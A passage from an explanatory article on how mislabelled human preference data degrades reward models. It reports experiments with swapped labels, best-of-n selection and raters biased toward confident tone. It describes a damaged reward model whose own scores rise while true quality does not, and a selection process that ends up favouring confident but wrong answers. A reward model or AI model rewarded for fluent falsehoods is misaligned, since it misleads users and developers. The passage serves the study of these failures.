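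That will be harder to get for ordinary preference labels than for textbook puzzles, which have known answers and may resemble many the judge has seen. A judge comparing two medical answers may itself be swayed by a confident tone, and would then give more weight to the wrong labels. Horter and colleagues also acknowledge that letting an AI model reinterpret people's stated preferences risks paternalism. This objection is strongest when the designers want to know which response people like, because there is then no separate correct answer to recover.

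### How much damage do wrong labels do?

Discounting labels might be unnecessary if reward models worked well despite many label errors. In Wu's experiment with randomly swapped labels, the two reward models were trained on 160,800 comparisons and tested on 8,552 that kept their original labels. The table shows results for the smaller model.

| Training labels swapped | Drop in accuracy | Test pairs on which the favored response changed |
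|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can hold up while the gaps between scores shrink. But halving the average gap still took swapping about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Because a guess is wrong only half the time, those swaps do as much harm as replacing about a third and two thirds of the labels with guesses, which implies a high tolerance for guessing. These percentages don't include the errors already in the original labels.

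Small changes in accuracy can still matter once a developer uses the scores. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 requests and had each damaged reward model pick the best. When half the labels had been swapped, a reward model trained on the original labels scored the damaged model's picks no higher than random ones. Yet the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady improvement. Statistical tests could detect even the 10% swaps, but they required either training several models or having a model known to be clean for comparison.

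The harm also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal and changed the favored response on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the swapped pairs were the 30% with the widest gaps. Raters are also most likely to guess or have weak preferences when the comparison is close, so real errors may do more harm than random swaps at the same rate.

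None of these swaps simulates the errors raters make when they rely on the same cue. Random swaps affect confident and hesitant winners equally often, so they give the reward model no consistent signal about tone. Raters who judge by tone mostly err in favor of the confident response, and some of those pairs may have wide score gaps, because a fluent but false response can easily beat a hesitant, true one.

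A shared cue also distorts the usual accuracy test. Wu's experiment avoided this by leaving the test labels unaltered. Suppose the tone crowd labels both the training and the test comparisons, and one in five is a conflict item. About 17% of the labels are then wrong. A reward model that always favored the accurate response would match 83% of the test labels, while one that always favored the confident response would match 89%. The developer would choose the second model, even though it was wrong on every conflict item. Having specialists check a hundred conflict items would be enough to reveal the mistake.
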